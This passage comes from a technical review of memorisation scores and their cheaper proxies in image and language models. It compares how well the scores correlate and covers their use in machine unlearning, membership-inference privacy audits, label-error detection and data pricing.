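Kwok and colleagues compared ten difficulty scores on CIFAR-10. They computed eight of the scores themselves, averaging over 40 runs of a ResNet-20. These eight included average loss during training, the number of times a network forgets an example, and the variance of the loss gradient at the pixels. For the other two, ensemble agreement and holdout retraining, they used values that Carlini and colleagues had published, which came from a different network.

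Every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6, with ensemble agreement correlating least with the others. Kwok and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation. The first component accounted for about 85% of the variation and weighted all ten scores nearly equally, so they interpret it as a common notion of difficulty. Ensemble agreement, holdout retraining, the forgetting count and gradient variance each had a separate component, and these four components together accounted for about another 10%.

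The experiment can't show why ensemble agreement and holdout retraining correlate less with the other eight scores. They may measure something different, or the gap may arise only because their published values came from other models. Those values also weren't averaged over 40 runs, which made the other eight scores more stable, and noise lowers correlations. If noise made up 40% of the variance in one score, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.62.

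The median shift in rank between two sets of five runs was 3 to 10% of the dataset, but some shifts were larger. For the scores that Kwok and colleagues computed themselves, the 95% interval for these shifts reached 10 to 40% of the dataset, depending on the score. When they split the images into an easier half and a harder half, 5 to 20% of the images moved from one half to the other between the two sets of runs. Using the first principal component as a combined score did not make the ranking more stable.

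Kwok and colleagues conclude that a low-compute proxy can often replace a compute-intensive score such as memorisation, but memorisation scores were not among the ten they compared. They also point out that even unrelated difficulty scores correlate well, so a proxy needs a very high correlation to be distinguishable from them. By that standard, a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 with memorisation is weak evidence that a score measures anything more specific than difficulty.

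### Correlations with memorisation scores

Zhao and Triantafillou measured the rank correlation between holdout retraining and memorisation scores on two ResNets. Zhao and colleagues later reported the same ResNet figures and added two patch-based networks, known as vision transformers. Both papers also tested four scores that Jiang and colleagues had proposed, each an average over the epochs of a single training run:

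- Confidence is the probability on the recorded label.
- Maximum confidence is the highest probability on any label.
- Entropy measures how widely the output spreads over the labels.
- Accuracy is the share of epochs in which the network gets the example right.

The table gives the sizes of the correlations and leaves out their signs, which depend only on the direction of each score.

| Proxy | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | CIFAR-100, Swin-Tiny |
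|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Maximum confidence | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Holdout retraining has the lowest correlation in every column. Its best value, 0.67, accounts for 45% of the variation in the memorisation ranks, and its worst, 0.45, accounts for 20%. Noise in the memorisation scores can't explain the low correlation for ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, because confidence has a correlation of 0.79 with the same scores.

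Holdout retraining ignores the recorded label, but that is probably not the main reason either, because maximum confidence also ignores it and has correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. A likelier reason is that these averages include early epochs, when the network has not yet fitted the odd shirt and still classifies it by its resemblance to other pictures. Those early predictions give some indication of what an out-model would predict, whereas holdout retraining begins only after the network has fitted the example.

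Feldman and Zhang wrote in 2020 that memorisation is "not directly related" to the five scores from 2019, although both identify atypical examples and outliers. This is true of the definitions, since none of the five scores compares models trained with and without the example, but Feldman and Zhang did not report any correlations. The later results show that holdout retraining and memorisation are clearly related in practice, though hardly more closely than any two difficulty scores are to each other.

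Neither group tested ensemble agreement against memorisation scores. Kwok and colleagues tested it only against other measures of difficulty, and combining their results with the table does not fill the gap. If two scores have correlations of $a$ and $b$ with a third, the correlation between them must lie in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, average accuracy during training has a correlation of 0.71 with memorisation. If ensemble agreement had a correlation of 0.6 with average accuracy, its correlation with memorisation could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.99. The variance decomposition suggests that the correlation with memorisation is fairly high for an ensemble trained on random subsets, but not necessarily for one that varies only the seed.

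### The order in which a network learns

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered ranking examples by when a network learns them, but rejected the idea because different architectures gave different orders. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) returns to the idea, on the reasoning that networks learn general patterns early and memorise individual examples later. It uses the first training step after which the network's prediction for an example stays correct, and finds a moderate correlation between this step and memorisation scores.

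A single learning time is a noisy measure, because a network may learn an example in one epoch and lose it in the next. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, instead add up an example's loss over the whole of training:

$$\mathrm{CSL}(i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_i(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$. They call this cumulative sample loss. Ordinary training already computes these losses, so recording them costs almost nothing.

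For the usual classification loss, cumulative sample loss sums the negative logarithm of the probability that the confidence proxy averages. The two scores therefore contain much the same information, but the logarithm gives more weight to epochs in which the network is badly wrong. Suppose the odd shirt's label gets a probability of 0.01 for ten epochs and 0.99 for the next ten, while an ambiguous picture's label gets 0.5 for all twenty. Both have an average confidence of 0.5, but the cumulative loss is 46.2 for the shirt and 13.9 for the ambiguous picture.

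Ravikumar and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the training procedure, that the average memorisation score has an upper limit that rises with average cumulative loss. In their plots for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the relationship between the two averages is nearly a straight line. Both results are for averages over groups of examples, which can lie close to a line even when individual examples are widely scattered around it.

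They also found that CIFAR-100 images with higher memorisation scores tend to need smaller adversarial changes to change the model's prediction. So adversarial distance, the score that holdout retraining resembled in the 2019 results, is also related to memorisation on average.

Scores that depend on the loss can be misleading when a photograph's background predicts its label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against a matching background. Networks learn the background first. In a simplified model, they prove that early in training the loss falls below ln 2 (about 0.69, the loss of an even guess) for birds on the usual background and rises above it for birds on the unusual one, whatever the bird looks like. A common bird on an unusual background can therefore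 get a higher score than a rare bird on a usual one. The loss is then a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is to recognise, but not necessarily a worse proxy for memorisation. Networks trained without a photograph that has an unusual background may also rely on the background and get the label wrong, which would make the photograph's memorisation score high as well.

### Loss curvature and conflicting labels

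Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed a score that measures how sharply the loss bends around an image. The curvature here is with respect to the pixels, whereas influence functions use curvature with respect to the weights. Take a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, shift the image $x$ by a small multiple $h$ of it, and see how much the gradient of the loss changes:

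$$\big\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

The score measures how much a small change to the picture changes the gradient, averaged over several random vectors and all training epochs. It may be high if the network has fitted an odd picture without fitting anything close to it.

Zhao and Triantafillou measured rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.70 between loss curvature and memorisation on their two ResNets, slightly higher than the correlations between holdout retraining and memorisation. But curvature took far longer to compute.

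| Proxy | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Share of one retraining | Seconds, CIFAR-100 | Share of one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73 | 17% | 509 | 8% |
| Holdout retraining | 69 | 16% | 209 | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 844 | 197% | 15,143 | 243% |

The comparison implies that computing the memorisation scores takes about 5 days for CIFAR-10 and 237 days for CIFAR-100. Any of the proxies takes much less time. Confidence usually offers the best balance of computing time and accuracy, but it requires recording the model's outputs during training.

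Two later papers develop these ideas. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels during training, which requires little extra computation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies curvature to models that generate images from noise.

Loss curvature also detects duplicated images with conflicting labels, which memorisation scores miss. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs, such as the same child labelled both "girl" and "baby". On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang missed these images because they stopped training before the networks had fitted every example, and because their random subsets often contained only one of the two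 copies.

The definition of the memorisation score gives another reason. If the two copies are identical, a network must give both the same output, so it can get at most one of them right. Suppose it predicts each label half the time when both copies are in the training set, and always predicts "baby" when the copy labelled "girl" is removed. The "girl" copy then has a memorisation score of 0.5, compared with 1 for a picture that networks always get right when they train on it and never when they don't. Copies that differ by a few pixels can score higher, because a network can learn to tell them apart.

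### What an overall correlation hides

Most training examples have low memorisation scores, and rank correlation gives errors among them the same weight as errors among the highly memorised ones. If a proxy orders a whole dataset correctly except for randomly shuffling the most memorised tenth, its expected rank correlation is 0.999. A proxy that orders the top tenth perfectly and randomly shuffles the rest has an expected correlation of only 0.27, although it would be much more useful for finding memorised examples.

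Shuffling a block of consecutive ranks that contains a fraction $f$ of the examples lowers the expected correlation from 1 to $1 - f^3$, so misordering within a small group barely changes it.

Ravikumar and colleagues measured agreement separately for the most memorised images. They used Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which treats each set of scores as a vector and measures the angle between the two. These are their results for CIFAR-100.

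| Proxy | Pearson, all images | Pearson, top 5,000 | Cosine, all images | Cosine, top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Forgetting count | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

For every proxy, the Pearson correlation is much lower among the most memorised images. On ImageNet, it drops from 0.64 over all images to 0.21 among the top 50,000 for cumulative sample loss, and from 0.33 to 0.05 for loss curvature.

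Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the scores vary less within the top group. If both scores were normally distributed, restricting the comparison to the top tenth would lower a correlation of 0.79 to about 0.47. The observed 0.40 is not far below that, so cumulative sample loss may be only slightly less accurate for highly memorised images than for the rest, though it still can't rank them reliably.

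Cosine similarity instead makes the proxies look better at the top, mainly because of how it is calculated. The scores are never negative, so even unrelated sets of scores have a positive cosine similarity. If every image in the top group had the same memorisation score, random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would reach about 0.87, the same as loss curvature. Garg and colleagues also reported cosine similarities, 0.82 with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.90 among the top 5,000 images, so those figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

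A more direct test is to count how many of the proxy's highest-ranked examples the reference method also identifies. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) does this for privacy on CIFAR-10. Its reference is LiRA, a membership-inference attack that compares in-models with out-models. An example counts as vulnerable if LiRA identifies it as training data at a threshold that produces very few false alarms. The low-compute proxy is the interquartile range of an example's loss during training (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Of the 1% of examples with the widest range, 61% were vulnerable.

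The proxy agrees with its reference about as well as LiRA agrees with other compute-intensive attacks. LiRA and an attack that assumes the attacker has the same knowledge agree only partly on which examples are most vulnerable, so a proxy can't be expected to match any one reference perfectly.

Neither Zhao paper reports how much of holdout retraining's top tenth belongs to the most memorised tenth, but the rank correlations allow a rough estimate. If the holdout retraining and memorisation scores had a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.67 would mean an overlap of about 46%. A correlation of 0.91, the best for confidence, would mean about 72%. Chance would give 10%. The true overlap could be quite different, because scores with the same rank correlation can agree very well or very poorly at the top.

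### Memorised exceptions and uncommon submodes

Carlini and colleagues treat some disagreements between the scores as informative. They first combine the scores that correlate most. Adversarial distance and holdout retraining form a "boundary" score, and ensemble agreement and mean confidence form an "ensemble" score. (The paper names the first pair twice, evidently by mistake.) They then define three sets:

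- A memorised exception is in the best-represented 25% by the ensemble score, but in the worse half by both the boundary score and the privacy-based score.
- An uncommon submode is in the worst-represented 25% by the privacy-based score, but in the better half by the other scores.
- A canonical prototype is among the best represented by every score.

If the three rankings were independent, 6.25% of examples would be memorised exceptions. The rankings correlate strongly, so the actual share should be smaller, but it can be higher among unusual images. About 10% of the 5,000 biggest outliers by adversarial distance were memorised exceptions.

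The ensemble score ranks the dress-like shirt as well represented because every model has fitted it. But a small change to the picture, or a little training on other data, moves the prediction towards "dress", and models trained with strong privacy never learn to classify the item as a shirt. These results are what one would expect from an example with a high memorisation score.

Differential privacy makes the connection more precise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one example can't multiply the probability of any outcome by more than $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Applied to a correct prediction, this gives

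$$P_S(x_i \to y_i) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P_{S^{\setminus i}}(x_i \to y_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{mem}(i) \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no example can have a memorisation score above about 0.095. If a private model at that setting still classifies a picture correctly, it must rely almost entirely on the other examples. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ rises, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ the limit is 0.95, which rules out very little. The version researchers use for deep networks also allows a small additional probability of exceeding the limit. The limit applies only to the private model, so it doesn't directly bound the score for an ordinary network.

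Memorised exceptions also include pictures with debatable labels. In Fashion-MNIST, a cluster of sneakers that look like boots appears indistinguishable from a cluster of exceptions among the ankle boots. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues list exceptions in several pairs of classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "missile" and "projectile, missile", and "laptop" and "notebook". Such a picture may contain nothing to show which of the two labels it has, so a network can become confident only by memorising the label. An exception is therefore not necessarily rare or mislabelled.

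Uncommon submodes are small groups of similar examples. In MNIST, the rule found every handwritten 1 with serifs, the short strokes at the top and bottom. There are enough of these for an ordinary network to learn the pattern, but private training limits the effect of small groups as well as single examples. For a group of $k$ examples, the factor in the privacy guarantee grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so a small group can have only a small effect when $\varepsilon$ is small.

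The memorisation score would miss such a group, because if one example with serifs is removed, the others still support its label. The privacy-based score can find the group, but neither ensemble agreement nor holdout retraining would find it alone, because both rank its members as well represented.

These sets are more reliable as a whole than for any individual picture. The rules use sharp cut-offs, so retraining with new seeds could easily move a picture near a cut-off into or out of the set of exceptions.

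## What happens when the scores are put to use

A proxy that correlates only moderately with memorisation scores may still be good enough for a practical task. The most direct tests come from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, known as the forget set. These might be photographs someone wants deleted or images found to be mislabelled. Retraining without the forget set solves the problem exactly but takes the full training time, so unlearning algorithms adjust the existing weights instead.

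After successful unlearning, a model may still classify many of the forgotten examples correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model retrained without those examples may do the same, because it has learned from similar ones. A plain pair of trousers from Fashion-MNIST therefore needs almost no unlearning, while the dress-like shirt needs a lot.

### Unlearning in order of memorisation

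Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most algorithms do worse on forget sets with higher memorisation scores. They proposed a procedure called RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm) that handles easy and hard examples separately:

1. Score the examples in the forget set by memorisation, or by a proxy.
2. Split them into groups with low, medium and high scores.
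3. Unlearn the low group, treating the other two as data to keep for now.
4. Do the same for the medium group, then for the high group.

The RUM experiments used four unlearning algorithms. Fine-tune continues training on the remaining data and relies on the network to forget the removed examples, called the forget set. L1-sparse does the same with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. NegGrad+ also trains on the remaining data, while raising the loss on the forget set. SalUn gives the forget set random labels and changes only the weights that matter most to that set.

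The measure of success is called "tug-of-war", or ToW. Let $\Delta$ be the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and a retrained one. Then

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{remaining}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}).$$

A perfect match scores 1. If the two models differ by 10 points on the forget set, 1 point on the remaining data and 2 points on the test set, ToW is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.87.

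These are the results for CIFAR-10, with a forget set of 3,000 images. The control column uses three random groups to check that any gain comes from sorting the images rather than just from working in stages.

| Algorithm | All at once | Three random groups | Groups by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| L1-sparse | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
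| SalUn | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Grouping by memorisation clearly helps. The order of the groups seems to matter less, since ToW was similar when Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues processed them from high to low memorisation. They got the best result, 0.965, by leaving the low group alone, using Fine-tune on the medium group and SalUn on the high group.

The procedure has to be faster than retraining to be worth using. Zhao and Triantafillou report that NegGrad+ with RUM took 777 seconds on CIFAR-100, plus 209 seconds to compute the holdout retraining scores, compared with 6,430 seconds for retraining. On CIFAR-10, the same two steps took 441 seconds and retraining took 431, so the procedure saved no time. The benefit of grouping can also shrink over repeated rounds. Over five rounds on CIFAR-10, each removing another 3,000 images, NegGrad+ without grouping improved from 0.77 to 0.89, while the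 grouped version stayed near 0.90. The early rounds had removed many of the most memorised images, so the remaining images differed less in how memorised they were.

### Holdout retraining against confidence

Confidence, averaged over training, correlates much more strongly with memorisation than holdout retraining does. If that correlation determined how well unlearning works, confidence should give better results. Zhao and colleagues compared the two proxies within RUM on three vision transformers, one of which (DINOv2) was pretrained without labels. Each cell below gives ToW for confidence first and holdout retraining second.

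| Network and dataset | No unlearning | Fine-tune | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 0.940 / 0.891 | 0.934 / 0.928 | 0.969 / 0.916 | 0.975 / 0.956 |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.915 / 0.862 | 0.930 / 0.923 | 0.971 / 0.977 | 0.963 / 0.961 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 | 0.629 / 0.619 | 0.813 / 0.855 | 0.844 / 0.931 | 0.923 / 0.903 |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 0.665 / 0.670 | 0.774 / 0.822 | 0.867 / 0.975 | 0.835 / 0.870 |
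| DINOv2-Small, CIFAR-100 | 0.578 / 0.555 | 0.867 / 0.846 | 0.878 / 0.937 | 0.747 / 0.831 |

Holdout retraining gave the better result in seven of nine comparisons on CIFAR-100, but in only one of six on CIFAR-10. Each result is an average of three runs, and many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

Zhao and Triantafillou had already seen holdout retraining do well on convolutional networks. They suggest that it has an advantage because it uses the test images as well as the training images, and that data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped copies) shrinks this advantage. Their results loosely fit this explanation. Holdout retraining beat confidence for all four algorithms on CIFAR-10, where they didn't use augmentation. With augmentation, it beat confidence for two of the four on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

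But the comparison has a basic problem, because each proxy was tested on different images. Each forget set consists of the 1,000 images with the lowest scores under that proxy, 1,000 from the middle and the 1,000 with the highest. Even in the "no unlearning" column, where the original model is unchanged, ToW on CIFAR-10 is about 0.05 lower for holdout retraining, because the original model was further from the retrained one on the images in that forget set.

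The convolutional experiments allow a fairer comparison, because Zhao and Triantafillou also unlearned each forget set all at once. Subtracting that result from the RUM result gives the gain from grouping when the images are the same. Across the twelve combinations of algorithm and dataset, the gain averages 0.096 for both confidence and holdout retraining. On CIFAR-10, where holdout retraining had looked better for every algorithm, confidence gave the larger gain for three of the four algorithms.

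The best evidence for holdout retraining comes from NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, where holdout retraining led on all three transformers by 0.06 to 0.11 from nearly equal starting points. It also led on a ResNet-50, by 0.966 to 0.890, but three quarters of that lead was already there when NegGrad+ unlearned each set all at once (0.879 against 0.822), so most of it came from the choice of images. The transformer experiments don't include this all-at-once check for confidence. Equal starting points don't guarantee equal difficulty either, since Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues found that unlearning is harder when the network represents the forget set and the remaining data in similar ways.

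The 2026 benchmark lists the ResNet result as 0.866 instead of the earlier 0.966. The accuracies published in 2024 imply about 0.97, so 0.966 is probably right. If so, Swin-Tiny, at 0.975, barely beats the ResNet, although Zhao and colleagues present it as clearly ahead.

A proxy with a weaker correlation does about as well partly because RUM needs only three rough groups taken from far apart in the ranking, so it can tolerate many errors in the exact order. The overall correlation may also be a poor guide to the examples at the top. With ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, the retrained model got 94.1% of the confidence forget set right, slightly more than its 93.7% on test images. Accuracy on that set as a whole therefore hardly depended on training on it, although it was supposed to include the 1,000 most memorised images. The model got 89.2% of the holdout retraining set right, which suggests that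 holdout retraining, with a correlation of 0.45, had picked out more of the highly memorised images than confidence, with 0.79. On a ResNet-18 it was the other way round, with 50.4% for the confidence set and 62.9% for the holdout retraining set.

Drift under further training may also be useful to know in its own right, because most unlearning algorithms are forms of further training. A proper test would split the same forget set by each proxy in turn.

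Other researchers use memorisation scores to make unlearning tests harder. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) rank forget sets by score and report that their method has its largest advantage on the highly memorised ones.

### Detecting that an example was in the training set

Privacy auditors ask whether someone with access to a model can tell if a particular record was in its training data. For a hospital's model, a confident "yes" could reveal that a person was a patient there.

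Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, answer it with the same kind of ensemble as the subset estimator. Their test, LiRA, uses networks trained on random halves of the data, so each example has equal numbers of in-models (trained with it) and out-models (trained without it). For each example, LiRA records the probability $p$ that each network gives to the correct label and converts it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. It then fits one normal curve to the in-models' values and another to the out-models' values. LiRA computes the same value for the audited model and divides its likelihood under the in-model curve by its likelihood under the out-model curve. A higher ratio is stronger evidence that the example was in the training data.

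A crude test for membership guesses "in the training set" whenever the model predicts the recorded label. In the made-up example of the odd shirt, 98% of networks trained with it and 12% of those trained without it predict that label, so the test detects membership 98% of the time and gives a false alarm 12% of the time. The difference, 0.86, is the shirt's memorisation score. A high score therefore guarantees that the example's presence is detectable to at least that degree. *TRAP* (2026) generalises this connection by treating a definition of memorisation as a comparison between a model and a reference, and an attack as that comparison plus a decision rule.

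LiRA, a membership inference attack, can find evidence that a model trained on an example even when the example's memorisation score is zero. Suppose that models trained on a picture of trousers typically give the correct label a probability of 0.9999, and models trained without it give 0.999. All of them classify the picture correctly, so its memorisation score is zero. But LiRA compares the log-odds of these probabilities, which are 9.2 and 6.9. If the log-odds in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9.2 is 14 times as likely to come from a model that trained on the picture as from one that didn't.

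Carlini, Chien and colleagues also changed how researchers judge such tests. They argued that a test should find members while raising very few false alarms. An older test guesses that examples with a low loss were in the training set. On CIFAR-10 it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest. Many of those images had a low loss because they were easy. When false alarms were limited to 0.1% of non-members, LiRA detected 8.4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, while the older test detected almost none. A version of LiRA that uses only out-models detected at most a fifth fewer.

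Both Zhao benchmarks report a second unlearning measure, ToW-MIA, which replaces accuracy on the forget set with the output of a membership classifier. Holdout retraining scored better than confidence on this measure in all nine CIFAR-100 comparisons on transformers. But the classifier uses only the loss and applies the same rule to every image, much like the older test, so the results give little evidence of whether LiRA could still detect the most memorised of the forgotten images.

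Later work has mostly refined the comparison. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes RMIA, which compares the example with other, randomly chosen data points. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reuses the networks trained for LiRA to estimate memorisation scores. In four of the five datasets it examines, groups affected by misleading features, such as a background that points to the wrong class, had higher memorisation scores on average and were also more exposed to membership tests. This supports the earlier suspicion that an unusual background can make the classification of an ordinary bird depend on memorisation.

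Strong tests are still far from certain on larger models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), 713 of the 1,000 text samples with the highest LiRA scores had been in the training data, and the other 287 were false alarms.

### Finding label errors and choosing training data

Finding label errors requires a score that ranks wrong labels near the top of a list for someone to check. Ensemble agreement is at a disadvantage here because it ignores the label. The timing of forgetting does better, distinguishing mislabelled from correctly labelled pictures with a 94% success rate in the second-split experiments on CIFAR-10.

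Even at 94%, people can waste a lot of time checking correct labels when errors are rare. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, a cut-off that catches half of the wrong labels also flags 1.4% of the correct ones. About 80% of the flagged pictures would then be real errors in those experiments, which changed 10% of the labels, but only about 27% would be if 1% of labels were wrong. The rest would be unusual pictures with correct labels, and deleting them automatically would remove some of the atypical examples that help a network on rare cases.

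When choosing a smaller training set, the aim is instead to keep informative examples and drop redundant ones. Fazla and Hashemi compare several scores for this purpose on datasets with misleading backgrounds. One is EL2N, which measures how far a network's output probabilities are from the recorded label. It shares the weakness of other loss-based scores, since a bird's EL2N score changes considerably when the researchers remove the background.

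Their remedy is to compute two cumulative losses per picture. They first train a network to rely on the background, by giving extra weight to the pictures it already fits best. They then freeze it and add its log-probabilities to the output of a second network while training that one. Suppose the first network is given a picture of a landbird over water and assigns "landbird" a probability of 5%. The second network then has to overcome log-odds of 2.9 in favour of "waterbird", which pushes it to learn from the bird itself. The first network's losses indicate how hard the picture is to classify from the background, and the second's how hard it is to classify from the bird.

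Fazla and Hashemi used these two scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds training data, then trained an ordinary network on that subset. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background improved by 11.33%, and the method beat selection by existing scores. Holdout retraining and ensemble agreement each give only one number per picture, so neither can show whether the bird or the background is responsible for a high value, a distinction they were not designed to make.

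### Scores that a data supplier can raise

All these uses assume that nobody is trying to influence the scores, which is a poor assumption if money depends on them. Some proposals for data markets would pay sellers more for examples that have more influence on a model, and memorisation scores are one candidate for setting the price. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that a seller can raise these scores by altering only their own data, without knowing which scoring method the buyer uses.

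They demonstrated this on image classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found that low-compute proxies were vulnerable as well. The proxies included loss curvature, averages over training, such as mean confidence, and a score based on membership inference. Ensemble agreement and holdout retraining were not among them, but both also respond to unusual inputs, so they may also be vulnerable.

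The problem is hard to fix with a more accurate estimate because the manipulated examples really are memorised. The score correctly measures how much the model depends on an example to predict that example's label, but it doesn't follow that the example is worth paying for. Do and colleagues also argue mathematically that accurate training procedures will always allow such examples unless the training is stable, meaning that one record can change the model only slightly. Differential privacy provides that stability, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from honest suppliers' rare examples.

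A buyer could instead pay for measured improvement on test data that sellers never see, and use a high memorisation score only as a reason to inspect an example. Examples that someone has deliberately made memorable are less of a problem for an auditor looking for records that a model might expose, because the model may still reveal that those examples were in its training data.

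## Language and image-generating models, where retraining is rarely affordable

Models that generate text or images pose an extra privacy risk because they can output their training records as well as reveal that they trained on them. The effect of removing a training example is also harder to measure in these models, because few groups can afford to train a large language model twice, let alone thousands of times, and a generated text or image has no single correct label to check it against.

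Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. A model therefore makes hundreds of predictions for a single news article. Researchers score it by the share of tokens it predicts correctly or by the log-probability it assigns to the whole text. For image generators, they use the log-probability of the image or the training loss on it.

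### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the subset estimator to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Their score, counterfactual memorisation, is the average accuracy on a document's tokens among models trained on that document, minus the average among models trained without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) repeats this definition.

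They trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia. Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and 300 did not. Separate groups of only 96 models produced closely matching rankings.

On the news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones, so the mean score was about 0.165. Scores were highest for text with an unusual form, such as tables, foreign languages and passages in capital letters. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65, while a templated article about stock options scored 0.04. Reports of specific events often had fairly high scores. The hardest documents had low scores because even models trained on them failed to learn them, as can happen with mislabelled pictures.

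Zhang and colleagues also measured each training document's influence on held-out documents. One training article had an influence of 0.378 on a held-out article with the same text, equal to the training article's memorisation score. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on others. Many were low-quality text, which a model can learn only by memorising and which helps little with other documents.

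The models trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so these scores probably overstate how much such a model depends on a typical document.

### Why removing one copy may change nothing

Web text contains many near-duplicates, such as press releases that many sites reprint. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the training data. Among these articles, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score was −0.39.

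The size of the training subsets affects how quickly a document's score falls as its number of near-duplicates grows. When each model trains on a quarter of the data, 44% of the document's out-models will have trained on at least one of two near-duplicates, and 94% on at least one of ten. A document with only one or two near-duplicates can therefore get a substantial score, as with pictures.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this directly by further training 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five with the same question and nearly the same answer, with one token changed in each altered version.

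| Type of record | Self-influence, in loss | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 1.3 |

In the example shown for a record with near-duplicates, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four variants. The ratio in the last column therefore helps to distinguish a record with near-duplicates from one that the model doesn't depend on. It also works on photographs. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found an image with a self-influence of 0.6680 and another, almost identical-looking image whose influence on it was 0.6681.

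These models all started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment measures only the effect of leaving a record out of the later training. If the pretraining data contained the same facts, every model whose later training omitted the record had already been trained on them.

### Estimating the effect from one training run

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) estimates memorisation without retraining. The method requires a single training run with saved checkpoints, a record of when the model trained on each text, and a set of held-out texts. It uses difference-in-differences, a technique from economics that estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes over time in a group the policy affects with changes in an unaffected group.

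Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for the held-out texts. The estimated effect of training on the texts from step $g$, as it stands at checkpoint $c$, is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

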